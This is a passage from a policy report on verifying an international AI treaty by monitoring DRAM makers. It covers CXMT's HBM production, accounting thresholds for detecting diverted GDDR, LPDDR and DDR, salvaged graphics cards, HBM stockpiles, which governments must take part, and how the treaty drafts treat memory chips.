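CXMT's decision to start making HBM3E at such low yields is hard to explain without the control. Ordinary DRAM gives it higher margins and more than three times as many bits per wafer. According to Popa, CXMT's HBM will probably cost more than comparable foreign products, and Chinese buyers would normally not pay extra for a worse chip. But they cannot get enough foreign HBM, which can cost several times the usual price through unofficial channels, so CXMT has customers for its own. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess 2026) also connects the decision to China's memory shortage.

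The government may also push CXMT further than the market would. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Their estimate, which includes state influence, would raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1% to 12%. These analysts sell their models to investors, and CXMT has missed its HBM dates before.

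One argument against this is that China was already trying to make its own memory. Hefei's city government put up 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan for CXMT in 2016, eight years before the control. CXMT and the packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics had reportedly made sample HBM chips by May 2024. CXMT has also advanced fastest in LPDDR, and was the first company to announce LPDDR6 production, even though Chinese phone makers can freely buy LPDDR from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

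The control may even have delayed CXMT. The same package in December 2024 tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment, and Hess mentions restrictions on critical equipment as a limit on CXMT's expansion. Because the two measures arrived together, the extra demand created by the control cannot be separated from the damage the equipment rules did to supply. Most likely, China would have made HBM anyway, but the shortage led it to start selling earlier and at a worse yield.

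Unlike with HBM, there is no sign of a Chinese GDDR programme that a control could accelerate. If a treaty made GDDR from the three makers traceable, it would create a reason to start one, and CXMT would begin with better transistors and faster pins than it had when it started on HBM. A three-firm GDDR list might therefore last a shorter time than the HBM list has, at least for GDDR6. Whether the treaty also restricted equipment would matter as much as the monitoring.

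### Signs of a new maker

Inspectors could watch for a fourth maker at each stage of its work. The lead times below are rough estimates based on how long Elpida and CXMT took.

| Sign | Time before first sales | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring of graphics-memory engineers | One to two years | A subsidiary or consultancy can employ them |
| Test dies with GDDR pins on wafers | About a year | Inspectors need access to the fab |
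| Orders for faster memory testers | About a year | Other fast memory needs them too |
| Orders for GDDR packages | Several months | Inspectors need the packaging firms' books |
| Samples sent to graphics-chip designers | Several months | A state customer would keep quiet |

Package orders look like the most useful evidence of whether CXMT is starting to make GDDR. CXMT contracts out all its packaging. A GDDR6 package has 180 contacts in a standard pattern, while the two LPDDR5X chips that CXMT showed in September have 496 and 245, so a packaging firm needs different base boards and test sockets for each. Two of CXMT's packaging contractors are next to its fab in Hefei, and one of them, Xinfeng, gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT, according to Wang and colleagues. Outsiders relied partly on this kind of evidence when they reported that CXMT's HBM3 was late, because CXMT had ordered enough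 supplies for samples but not for mass production.

Public announcements give less warning. On 1 August 2026, *CXMT's LPDDR6 Clears R&D Verification at 12.8 Gbps* (2026) relayed a Chinese report that the chip was close to finishing its development tests, and CXMT announced mass production about a month later. Patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, which may or may not be early enough. Registered chip layouts are a worse source of warning, because Chinese law allows a company to register a layout up to two years after it starts selling the chip. CXMT had four registered layouts in mid-2025, with first commercial use between April 2023 and December 2024.

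Inspectors could easily check for a new GDDR maker by examining firmware updates for Chinese graphics cards, which they could collect without anyone's permission. A card's firmware contains settings for the memory chips it supports, so an unfamiliar maker's code could appear in an update before the first card with its chips goes on sale. This check would miss memory made only for an accelerator that never leaves a government building. To detect that, inspectors would need to be inside CXMT's fabs.

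## How visible a diversion would be in each memory type

Even inspectors who could see every memory maker's accounts would notice missing chips only if the loss was large compared with the errors in those accounts. A hidden AI project needs about the same number of gigabytes whichever type of memory it uses, but the market for GDDR is much smaller than the markets for LPDDR, used in phones, and DDR, used in servers. Inspectors could therefore miss a loss of LPDDR or DDR even if they would notice a GDDR loss of the same size. A cheat may also not need new chips, because graphics cards already in use hold a great deal of GDDR.

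### Who buys each type

GDDR has fewer buyers than LPDDR or DDR. NVIDIA and AMD design nearly all the graphics processors that use it, and board makers such as ASUS, Gigabyte and Galax build many of the cards. Sony and Microsoft put 16 GB of GDDR6 in each PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X, according to DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service.

AI work uses a growing share of the rest. According to TrendForce, mid-range AI chips mainly use graphics memory, while high-end ones use HBM. TrendForce expected the RTX PRO 6000, including the 6000D version for China, to remain the main use of GDDR7 in servers in 2026 (*CPX and Rubin Integration*). Cost favours this use, since GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM by SemiAnalysis's estimate.

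Gaming cards are also becoming more useful for AI. In September 2026 NVIDIA launched DLSS 5, software that uses AI to improve lighting and detail in games. It needs about 731 MB of extra memory on an RTX 5090 at 4K resolution and could push players towards cards with 16 GB or more, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 Could Boost Graphics DRAM Demand* (2026).

LPDDR goes to far more companies, which make phones, tablets, laptops, watches and cars. CXMT alone names Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Honor, Transsion and Lenovo among its main customers. Some AI servers also use LPDDR. Each NVIDIA GB300 unit pairs two GPUs with a general-purpose processor that has up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, according to *Total Recall*, a report by analysts at the investment bank William Blair (Naji and Bilbao, 2026).

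Nearly every server and desktop PC uses DDR, as do many laptops. CXMT's server customers include Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Tencent. AI is also increasing demand for DDR. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes a shift from about one general-purpose processor for every four GPUs towards equal numbers, because AI agents need more ordinary computing to coordinate their work. A large order of DDR5 for an AI data centre is therefore normal.

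Many of these buyers never deal with the memory maker. CXMT made 73% of its main business revenue through distributors in the first half of 2025, and 86% in 2024. The distributors buy the chips outright, so CXMT's sales records may not show who used them. Its five largest customers accounted for 60% of that revenue. Inspectors could easily check those five, but some may be distributors with hundreds of customers of their own.

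### How much GDDR the world makes

No research firm appears to publish a current figure for yearly GDDR output in bits, but two rough calculations give a range.

The higher figure comes from GDDR's share of all DRAM. In 2020, DRAMeXchange estimated that graphics memory made up about 6% of the DRAM bits used worldwide. Naji and Bilbao estimate that makers shipped 41.0 billion GB of DRAM in 2025, and 6% of that is about 2.5 billion GB. The real amount is probably lower, because server memory and HBM have grown faster than gaming memory since 2020. Naji and Bilbao estimate that HBM alone made up 6.6% of the bits in 2025.

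The lower figure comes from counting products. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted 9.2 million graphics cards for desktop computers in the first quarter of 2025, and shipments rose by 27% in the second (I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25*). Jon Peddie Research (2025) counted 12.0 million for the third quarter, and GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q4'25 AIB report* gives 11.5 million for the fourth. The year's total is about 44 million cards, which would hold 440 million GB at an average of 10 GB each. Another 20 million consoles with 16 GB each would hold 320 million GB. The 10 GB average and the number of consoles are assumptions.

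These products add up to about 0.8 billion GB. The count leaves out laptops with their own graphics chips, which would add a good deal, so true output is probably between 0.8 and 2.5 billion GB a year. Consoles are unlikely to have raised the total since. *Memory Price Surge Squeezes Game Console Margins* (TrendForce, December 2025) forecast that console shipments would fall by 4.4% in 2026 because of memory prices.

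### One hidden cluster in three markets

Suppose a state wants to hide 100,000 accelerators with 96 GB each, as much memory as an RTX PRO 6000 has.

100,000 × 96 GB = 9.6 million GB

According to Omdia estimates in CXMT's prospectus, mobile devices used 10,099 million GB of DRAM in 2024, servers used 10,963 million GB and PCs used 4,101 million GB. The hidden cluster would need the equivalent of 0.095% of the mobile total or 0.088% of the server total.

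Omdia expected memory for mobile devices to grow by about 14% a year, memory for servers by 25% and memory for PCs by 12%. One year of growth at those rates gives about 11.5 billion GB for mobile devices in 2025 and 18.3 billion GB for servers and PCs together. In January 2026, Naji and Bilbao forecast that total DRAM shipments would grow by about 18% that year, which would not change the comparison much. Omdia sorts memory by device, not by type, so these totals only approximate those for LPDDR and DDR. Some laptops and AI servers use LPDDR, for example.

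The balance equation gives the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect, which is about 3.3 times the standard error of the accounts. The next table shows the size of cluster that this much memory could supply, first for a 1% error, as at a plutonium plant, and then for the 0.1% error that the testers' raw logs might allow.

smallest visible cluster = 3.3 × error × yearly volume ÷ 96 GB

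| Memory type | Calculated volume, 2025 | Share needed for 100,000 accelerators | Smallest visible cluster, 1% error | Smallest visible cluster, 0.1% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDDR, low estimate | 0.8 billion GB | 1.2% | 280,000 | 28,000 |
| GDDR, high estimate | 2.5 billion GB | 0.4% | 860,000 | 86,000 |
| LPDDR | 11.5 billion GB | 0.08% | 4.0 million | 400,000 |
| DDR | 18.3 billion GB | 0.05% | 6.3 million | 630,000 |
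| HBM, for comparison | 2.7 billion GB | 0.4% | 930,000 | 93,000 |

The HBM volume is Naji and Bilbao's estimate. GDDR output is probably no larger than HBM output, so a missing gigabyte would be about as noticeable in either.

With an error of 1%, a diversion of memory for 100,000 accelerators would go unnoticed in every type. With an error of 0.1%, inspectors would detect it in GDDR, but only barely if the high estimate is right. They would still miss it in LPDDR and DDR, where the cluster would have to be at least four and six times as large, respectively, to be detected. Depending on the estimate, a diversion is about 5 to 14 times as visible in GDDR as in LPDDR.

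Limiting the error to 0.1% would be difficult. Naji and Bilbao put total DRAM shipments in 2024 at 32.4 billion GB, while Omdia's figures add up to 28.7 billion. The difference is almost 400 times the memory in the hidden cluster. Inspectors inside the fabs would be much more accurate than market analysts, who partly disagree about what to count, but reaching 0.1% would require a very large improvement on the analysts' figures.

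Unsold chips could make a diversion particularly hard to see. CXMT sold about 98% of its output by capacity in 2024 but only 89% in the first half of 2025. If it shipped about 4% of the world's bits in those six months, roughly its share of revenue, it added about 85 million GB to its stock. That is almost nine times what the cluster needs, and inspectors would have to count it.

Inspectors can improve their chances of detecting a diversion by accounting for each maker's output separately. Taking all 9.6 million GB from a firm with a third of the GDDR market would remove between 1.2% and 3.6% of its output. Taking it from a firm with a quarter of the LPDDR market would remove about 0.3%, which is roughly the smallest share inspectors could detect even with an error of 0.1%. A cheat could respond by taking less from each of several firms, but would then need more accomplices.

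If a maker secretly made GDDR on wafers declared as DDR, this advantage would disappear, because the chips would never enter the GDDR accounts. GDDR7 takes about 1.7 times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as standard DRAM, according to TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025), which relays a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times. The cluster would therefore take as much capacity as about 16 million GB of ordinary memory. World capacity in 2026 was expected to be about 40 billion GB, so the missing wafers would be 0.04% of it and no easier to notice than missing DDR.

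A cluster of 1,000 RTX PRO 6000 cards could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 96 days. The cards hold only 96,000 GB in total, at most 0.012% of a year's GDDR. Accounting for memory could at best keep a secret programme below tens of thousands of accelerators, but it could not prevent a forbidden training run on a cluster this small.

### How a false order would look

A cheat who bought through a front company would have to invent a believable use for the chips. In LPDDR, 9.6 million GB would supply 800,000 phones with 12 GB each, fewer than one in a thousand of the phones sold in a year. It would also supply 20,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, which a large cloud company could order for one site. The same amount of DDR would fill 100,000 server modules of 96 GB.

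A false use for GDDR is harder to invent. The same amount would supply 600,000 consoles, or about 3% of a year's production, and only two large companies make consoles that use it. If it went into 16 GB graphics cards instead, it would supply about 1.4% of the year's desktop cards. A small board maker that suddenly bought that much would stand out, because the memory suppliers and the processor designers both know how many cards it normally builds. The small number of buyers may therefore help inspectors more than the size of the market does.

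Diversion is harder to spot during a shortage, when many buyers order more memory than they need. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) describe in *Memory Mania* how computer makers and cloud companies ordered the same memory two or three times over during the pandemic chip shortage, and how suppliers struggled to separate real demand from panic. Buyers had the same reason to over-order in 2026. A phone maker with twice the memory it needed could therefore give an inspector a reasonable explanation, and the inspector would have to wait to see whether the chips ended up in phones.

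The cost of the memory would not deter a government. GDDR6 rose from $2.80 to $8.40 per gigabyte between late October 2025 and September 2026, according to TrendForce, citing Chosun Biz. Even at the higher price, 9.6 million GB costs about $81 million.

### Memory already in graphics cards

Monitoring the makers covers only new chips, and millions of people already own GDDR. Jon Peddie Research forecast in December 2025 that 152 million desktop graphics cards would be in use in 2029. Its next quarterly forecast was 172 million in 2028. At 8 GB per card, the lower forecast amounts to about 1.2 billion GB. The hidden cluster needs 0.8% of that, which is the memory of 1.2 million cards. The two forecasts differ by 20 million cards, so nobody could notice the loss from market statistics.

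Workshops in China already reuse this memory. They began rebuilding NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming cards for AI after the United States restricted exports of the card to China in late 2023. Some now sell versions with 48 GB of GDDR6X, twice the original amount, and hardware reviewers have bought and tested them. If all the memory comes from old cards, each 48 GB card needs the chips from two of them. The total amount of GDDR stays the same, but more of it ends up on boards that can run large AI models.

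Scaling this up would be slow but possible. The example cluster needs the memory of 400,000 RTX 4090s, or 4.8 million chips of 2 GB. If a workshop could strip 100 cards a day, 40 workshops would need 100 days. The older chips would also limit the design. A card with a 512-bit bus holds only 64 GB when built with 2 GB chips, so the state would get 150,000 smaller accelerators instead of 100,000 with 96 GB. Some chips would fail after years of use, and the state would still need a processor whose memory controller works with the older chips.

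High prices make salvage more attractive. At $8.40 per gigabyte, the GDDR6 on an old 12 GB card would cost about $100 to buy new. A treaty that made new chips harder to get would raise the value of old ones further, and ordinary repair shops would join the trade. Inspectors could watch for bulk purchases of used cards, but the cards pass through thousands of small dealers and private sellers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could help only by identifying a batch after someone had found the cluster.

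### Finished cards

The simplest way to divert memory is to buy finished graphics cards and leave the memory on them. A state could buy 100,000 RTX PRO 6000 cards through front companies, or 300,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards with 32 GB each, and install them in a hidden building. Every memory maker's accounts would still balance, because the chips went to a real card maker that used them in its cards.

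Inspectors would do better to track graphics cards than memory chips. Each RTX PRO 6000 has 32 memory chips but only one processor, and a single company designs the processors. Memory records would add a cross-check. If a board maker declared 1 million of these cards but received 40 million of the 3 GB chips, it could have used the extra 8 million chips to build another 250,000 cards. This check would not catch a cheat who bought declared cards under a false name.

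The cards are also hard to track. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a few large distributors of NVIDIA's AI chips, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply many smaller resellers. Under American rules, NVIDIA and the server builders are generally not responsible for a later resale unless they knew about the buyer's plans. Gaming cards are even harder to track because shops sell them to anyone.

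The best tools for tracing AI hardware work on the processor or the whole card. Avellar and Grunewald rate two new methods highly. In one, an auditor asks the owner at short notice to send back a randomly chosen AI chip. In the other, trusted servers measure how long an AI chip takes to answer a signal, which sets an upper bound on its distance from them. A memory chip cannot answer such a signal by itself. So for finished cards, monitoring the three GDDR makers adds little to monitoring NVIDIA, AMD and the board makers.

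Memory makers matter more to monitoring when a state builds its own processors, because it then needs loose GDDR chips. Few companies have a reason to buy these, so an unfamiliar customer would attract attention. The state could avoid that by removing the memory from finished graphics cards, but this would take labour and it would have to accept weaker accelerators.

### Stockpiles and leaks of HBM

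HBM is a real test of how well three suppliers can keep memory from a determined buyer. It has the same three makers as GDDR, a similar volume and even fewer buyers. A treaty with international inspectors could do better than the American export control of December 2024, which had none, but the ways around the control would also work against a treaty.

In August 2024, four months before the control, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and several Chinese start-ups were stockpiling HBM from Samsung because they expected restrictions. China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, according to one of the agency's sources. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that about 13 million stacks had reached China, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each. At 16 GB a stack, that is about 208 million GB, which is 22 times the memory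 in the example cluster and 14% of the 1.5 billion GB of HBM that Naji and Bilbao estimate was shipped worldwide in 2024. Most of these purchases were legal when the companies made them.

A treaty would give even more warning, since governments would probably negotiate it in public for months or years. A state could use that time to buy GDDR from ordinary distributors, and buying 9.6 million GB would be far less conspicuous than China's HBM purchases. These chips belong to the opening stock in the balance equation, so if the state did not declare them, the opening figure would be wrong but the accounts would still balance every year.

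HBM also left the monitored category when it was packaged with a processor. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that, after the American control took effect, some HBM still reached China in packages with a simple, cheap processor. The rule covers HBM sold separately, while officials judge a combined package mainly by what its processor can do. If the report is right, Samsung's records would have shown an ordinary-looking sale to a customer outside China. The claim comes from industry analysts, not a court, so the amounts are uncertain.

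Treaty inspectors would need to count the memory inside every product that crosses a border. The list of products to check would be fairly short for GDDR, mostly graphics cards and consoles, but for LPDDR and DDR it would include most of the world's electronics.

Inspectors also can't learn where the hardware is by counting the makers' output. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of the leading AI chips Epoch AI could not link to a particular owner, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million elsewhere, held by a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Most of these chips carry HBM from the same three firms. Inspectors, unlike Epoch, could demand the firms' sales records for the years before the treaty. For GDDR, those records would identify the few companies that had bought large amounts, and inspectors could ask each what it had built.

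## What changes with the countries inside the agreement

Inspectors can demand a memory maker's records only if a government with power over that maker lets them. The share of each memory type that a treaty covers therefore depends on which countries sign it as well as on the number of makers. The three GDDR makers are based in South Korea and the United States, which are allies. LPDDR and DDR also have makers in China, the country those allies would most likely be negotiating with.

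### Suppliers by government

Two governments may have authority over the same fab. A company's home government can order it to report production and sales at all its plants, including those abroad, while the host government decides whether inspectors may enter. South Korea holds both powers over Samsung's DRAM production. The powers are split for SK Hynix's DRAM production in China and for Micron's production outside the United States, where it makes most of its DRAM.

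| Government | DRAM companies based there | Share of world DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Foreign companies' DRAM fabs there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix | 66.5% | None |
| United States | Micron | 20.6% | None |
| China | CXMT, Fujian Jinhua | About 9% | SK Hynix in Wuxi |
| Taiwan | Nanya, Winbond, PSMC | 3.0% | Micron in Taichung and Taoyuan |
| Japan | None of the ranked makers | 0% | Micron in Hiroshima |

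Each country's share is the sum of TrendForce's figures for its companies, as Evertiq reports them, except China's, which comes from CXMT's own accounts. On these figures, the HHI for DRAM is about 4,940 when firms are grouped by country and about 2,760 when each firm counts separately.

A treaty needs South Korea's participation more than any other government's. If GDDR sales divide among the three makers roughly as all DRAM or HBM sales do, Korean companies make between 76% and 79% of it, far more than CXMT's share of any memory type. South Korea's two companies had 72% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and 63% a year later, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, mostly because CXMT grew. TrendForce's figures for the second quarter of 2026, in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), give them 64.3%,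 and their share rose by about two points in the third quarter.

Japan has no large DRAM company, but it controls access to Micron's Hiroshima fab, which may have made the company's first GDDR7. Taiwan is harder to fit into a treaty because most states do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could open Micron's Taiwanese fabs to inspectors, though China would have to tolerate it.

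### When every producer state takes part

If all five governments take part and CXMT reports like the other makers, inspectors can monitor practically all GDDR, LPDDR and DDR. LPDDR and DDR have more makers than GDDR, which then means more work for inspectors but leaves no gap in coverage.

Covering LPDDR and fast DDR as well as GDDR adds modest work at the fabs. The GDDR makers have nine main DRAM sites. The other two types add CXMT's fabs in Hefei and Beijing and Nanya's in Taiwan, for a total of about twelve. With two resident inspectors per site, as at American nuclear power plants, GDDR would need 18 people and all three types 24, although sites with several fabs would need more. Inspectors checking only GDDR would already need access to Wuxi, Hiroshima and Taiwan, so the number of governments stays at five. They would also have to count the LPDDR and DDR wafers at the nine GDDR sites.

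Most of the difference in workload comes after the chips leave the fab, because LPDDR and DDR have far more buyers than GDDR.

Coverage on paper also assumes that the reports are honest, but a government could order a maker to falsify them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists ways to detect false reports about AI chips that would also work for memory. Inspectors could measure output directly with instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supply, look for undeclared purchases of materials, and check the sales of companies that supply fabs, which might reveal an undeclared fab. Such evidence would help find chips that never entered the books, which the balance equation cannot detect. Some of it would come from outside the inspected country, since DRAM makers everywhere, including CXMT, depend on equipment from a few American, Japanese and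 Dutch companies.

Employees could also supply evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If a whistleblower's own government had ordered the diversion, asylum would protect them better than immunity abroad.

### When China stays out

Without China, the agreement would still cover every company known to make GDDR, because none of them is Chinese. It would lose CXMT's output, which is about 18% to 24% of LPDDR and 6% of DDR if CXMT's product mix is still that of 2025. But TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* reports that CXMT's revenue from servers, which use mostly DDR, has overtaken its revenue from mobile devices for the first time. If LPDDR now brings in 45% of CXMT's revenue and DDR 55%, CXMT makes about 12% to 16% of LPDDR and 10% of DDR. The 45% is a guess, but the gap is clearly shrinking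 in LPDDR and growing in DDR.

| Memory type | Coverage with all producer states | Coverage without China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDDR | About 100% | About 100%, but without visits to Wuxi |
| LPDDR | About 100% | 76% to 88% |
| DDR | About 100% | 90% to 94% |

The Wuxi fab makes the GDDR figure less reliable, because SK Hynix does not disclose whether it makes GDDR there. South Korea could order SK Hynix to report what the fab produces, but inspectors could not go there to check. China might also block the reports. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and China could apply a similar rule to treaty inspectors. For LPDDR and DDR, the fab could matter as much as CXMT. If it brought in a third of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue, it would account for nearly 10% of world DRAM revenue.

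CXMT is now listed and publishes quarterly accounts, so inspectors would know roughly how large the CXMT gap was, but not who had bought the chips. A treaty member that wanted to cheat could try to buy them, although CXMT earned only 3% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China and Hong Kong. If CXMT made about 5% of the 41 billion GB of DRAM shipped in 2025, its exports still came to roughly 60 million GB, six times what the example cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs.

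Members could respond by treating CXMT's chips as contraband. Inspectors who found one in a member state's data centre would not need to trace the sale, because no declared buyer should have it. But Chinese phones and laptops containing CXMT memory would still enter member states, so the rule would have to cover loose chips, memory modules and accelerators but exempt consumer devices.

China would also be outside the limits on AI and could openly build the forbidden clusters with CXMT's LPDDR, so the gap in memory coverage would be a small part of the problem. The members' main tool would then be export control. GDDR would be the easiest of the three types to deny to China, at least until CXMT learned to make it.

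### When the United States and China verify each other

Scher and Thiergart framed their verification work around how the American and Chinese governments could check a bilateral agreement. A strictly bilateral agreement would not be enough to monitor most of the world's memory, because Micron and CXMT together have about 30% of world DRAM revenue. The two governments would also need South Korea's agreement. For GDDR, inspectors under a bilateral agreement could monitor only Micron, which probably makes between a fifth and a quarter of it, and most of Micron's fabs are in Japan and Taiwan.

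If South Korea, Japan and Taiwan cooperate, all GDDR can be inspected, but this helps the United States more than China. American officials can question Micron at home and the other two makers in South Korea, a close ally. China has no GDDR maker of its own, so it would have to rely on proof from companies under American or allied authority that none of their chips are going into hidden American clusters.

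China would have reason to suspect that Washington could quietly tell Samsung and SK Hynix where to sell GDDR, since the United States showed in December 2024 that it could tell them where not to sell HBM. But a secret supply order is much harder to arrange than a public ban, because managers in another country would have to falsify records and keep silent. Both companies also have a great deal to lose in China, where they have large factories and many customers.

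GDDR may not be what China most wants to check. An American developer can buy accelerators with HBM, so a secret American project would probably use those, either new or from the large stock already in the country. China would learn more from records of HBM and processors. The same three companies make both HBM and GDDR, so an agreement to open their fabs for HBM could cover GDDR with little extra work.

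Opening the fabs to Chinese inspectors is the difficult part. South Korean prosecutors already suspect leaks from Samsung to CXMT, and an inspector who could count good dies would learn the yield. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) calls this kind of conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and describes it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. The paper deals mainly with state and military secrets, but commercial secrets create the same resistance.

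One solution is to have a device count the dies. For data centres, Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices with a simple, open design that both sides have examined and a physical limit on how much information can leave. A similar device attached to a fab's memory testers could count the good dies of each type and release only the monthly totals. Both sides could take a random sample of the devices apart. China would learn how much GDDR Samsung made but not how many dies failed. Nobody has built such a device for a memory fab, and it would not show where the chips went next.

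The United States would need the same access to CXMT. Nearly all of CXMT's chips stay in China, so American inspectors could learn almost nothing about their use from foreign customs records. They would want production counts from its plants in Hefei and Beijing, the packaging contractors' records and visits to large buyers. China could offer these in return for access to the three GDDR makers. The exchange would look uneven to the American side, because it would involve one Chinese company and three others, two of which are South Korean. South Korea would therefore have to take part for the bargain to work.

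Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council would approve short-notice inspections. Its first members are the United States and China alone, and it acts by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect to add states with particular leverage over AI development. A government with authority over companies that earn two thirds of the world's DRAM revenue has a good claim to a seat.

Short-notice inspections would also be new in practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand one at any site in another member state, and the host cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. A government might hesitate to be the first to demand one, especially at an ally's fab.

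### Switching to a less monitored memory

Even if monitoring covered all GDDR, a violator could use another type of memory. Baker and colleagues make the general point in their verification framework that a rational violator chooses the route where detection is least likely, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch a GDDR diversion 90% of the time and an LPDDR diversion 20% of the time. If both types would serve the violator equally well, the overall chance of detection is 20%, and it stays at 20% even if the GDDR figure rises to 99%.

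Baker and colleagues add that their rule ignores cost. If LPDDR makes the project slower or more expensive, some cheats will still prefer GDDR. Let p be the chance of detection for each type, c the cost of building the cluster with it and F the loss the cheat would suffer if caught. The cheat chooses GDDR as long as:

c(GDDR) + p(GDDR) × F < c(LPDDR) + p(LPDDR) × F

Monitoring of GDDR therefore stops adding deterrence when its detection rate reaches:

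p(LPDDR) + [c(LPDDR) − c(GDDR)] ÷ F

Suppose, with invented figures, that switching to LPDDR costs an extra $500 million, being caught would cost $5 billion and inspectors detect 20% of LPDDR diversions. The limit is then 20% plus $500 million / $5 billion, or 30%. If inspectors detected more than 30% of GDDR diversions, a government would do better to switch to LPDDR. Monitoring GDDR can therefore impose at most the cost of switching away from it, and that cost matters less to a government that would lose more by being caught.

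Switching between LPDDR and GDDR is not much of a disadvantage for inference. Intel's D-Series card with LPDDR5X and NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 with GDDR7 both have about 1.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so a cheat who can buy finished cards of either kind loses almost no bandwidth by switching.

A state that designs its own processor gives up more by using LPDDR instead of GDDR. At the same bandwidth, LPDDR5X needs three times as many data lines as GDDR7, and these have to leave the processor at its edge. According to *MemExplorer* (2026), a study of memory for AI chips, accelerators typically use two edges for memory and keep the others for links to other chips and the rest of the computer. A processor that uses LPDDR therefore needs a larger chip, less bandwidth or fewer of those links. Losing links would hurt training most, because training spreads one job over many processors that constantly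 exchange results.

LPDDR has advantages that offset some of the penalty. LPDDR5X's slower signals need simpler circuits, which would suit a state making processors on older lithography machines, and LPDDR also provides more capacity. A state that already had a working GDDR7 processor would probably need a couple of years to redesign it for LPDDR, but one starting from nothing could choose LPDDR for these advantages.

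A switch to LPDDR might require more memory in total. One hundred thousand accelerators with 160 GB each, the capacity of Intel's card, would need 16 million GB of LPDDR instead of 9.6 million GB of GDDR. The diversion would still be harder to detect, because 16 million GB is only about 0.14% of the world's yearly LPDDR, while 9.6 million GB is 0.4% to 1.2% of the world's GDDR. With an accounting error of 0.1%, inspectors could reliably detect diversions of 0.33% or more, so switching would take the project from above the limit of detection to well below it.

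The penalty is also likely to shrink. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reports that by 2025 the price of DDR had fallen to 0.54 times its 2022 level per gigabyte and 0.45 times per unit of bandwidth, while both prices rose for HBM. It predicts that DDR and HBM prices will keep diverging in the long run, despite the price surge of 2026. That gives chip companies a commercial reason to design accelerators around cheap memory. Each such design makes LPDDR or DDR easier for a cheat to use, because its designers have already solved the engineering problems.

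A cheat could even avoid DRAM for most of the work. Groq and Cerebras, two American chip designers, store model weights in SRAM, a faster kind of memory built into the processor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Groq's chips hold only hundreds of megabytes each. At 500 MB per chip, a 70 GB model would need 140 chips. Because this route takes so many advanced chips, it suits a cheat who can get processors but not memory. Inspectors would have to stop it at the fabs that make the processors.

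Finally, a cheat could combine memory types. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations on several routes can add up to a large one. A project that took a third of its memory from each of GDDR, LPDDR and DDR would reduce its GDDR loss to the equivalent of about 33,000 accelerators, which inspectors could easily miss. The project would need several hardware designs and more accomplices, so this would be worthwhile only for a large state programme.

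This suggests assigning additional inspectors to LPDDR once GDDR diversion is so much more likely to be detected than LPDDR diversion that a cheat would benefit from switching. GDDR monitoring still helps against a cheat that is in a hurry, already has a GDDR design, or cannot design a processor with a memory bus wide enough for LPDDR.

### What the treaty drafts cover

Existing proposals would not provide most of this monitoring, because they focus on AI chips and include little about memory. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production and three would send inspectors into fabs, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues would control exports of chips not made for AI.

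That draft is also the most specific about memory. Article VI would require monitoring of new AI chips from fabrication until installation in a declared facility, and the steps it lists include making HBM. It does not mention GDDR, LPDDR or DDR, so their treatment depends on the draft's definitions. An "advanced computer chip" is any chip made on a process at least as fine as 28 nanometres, which includes all current GDDR, LPDDR5X and DDR5. An "AI chip" is one designed mainly for AI computation, or one that a user could effectively repurpose for it. Ordinary memory does not compute, so it would most naturally count as an advanced chip but not an AI chip.

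Article VI leaves trade in such chips between members unrestricted, so Samsung could sell a million GDDR7 chips to an unknown company in another member state without reporting the sale. Sales to non-members would need authorisation and tracking. If a country that assembles phones stayed out of the treaty, officials would have to track the memory for every phone made there. Under the draft, officials would therefore record far too much of the trade with outsiders and none of the trade between members, where a cheat would buy its chips.

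The rules on manufacturing equipment would also reach further than intended. Any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even between members, would need the consensus of the Executive Council. If HBM production counts as part of making AI chips, as Article VI suggests, the rule would also cover DRAM equipment, since the same machines make HBM, DDR and GDDR. The United States could then block CXMT's new machines, and China could block Micron's. Another article restricts research that advances the manufacture of "AI-relevant chips or chip components". If an annex counted GDDR as such a component, the restriction could keep CXMT from developing it, leaving only the three current makers. It would also stop those three from improving their own products, which they would oppose.

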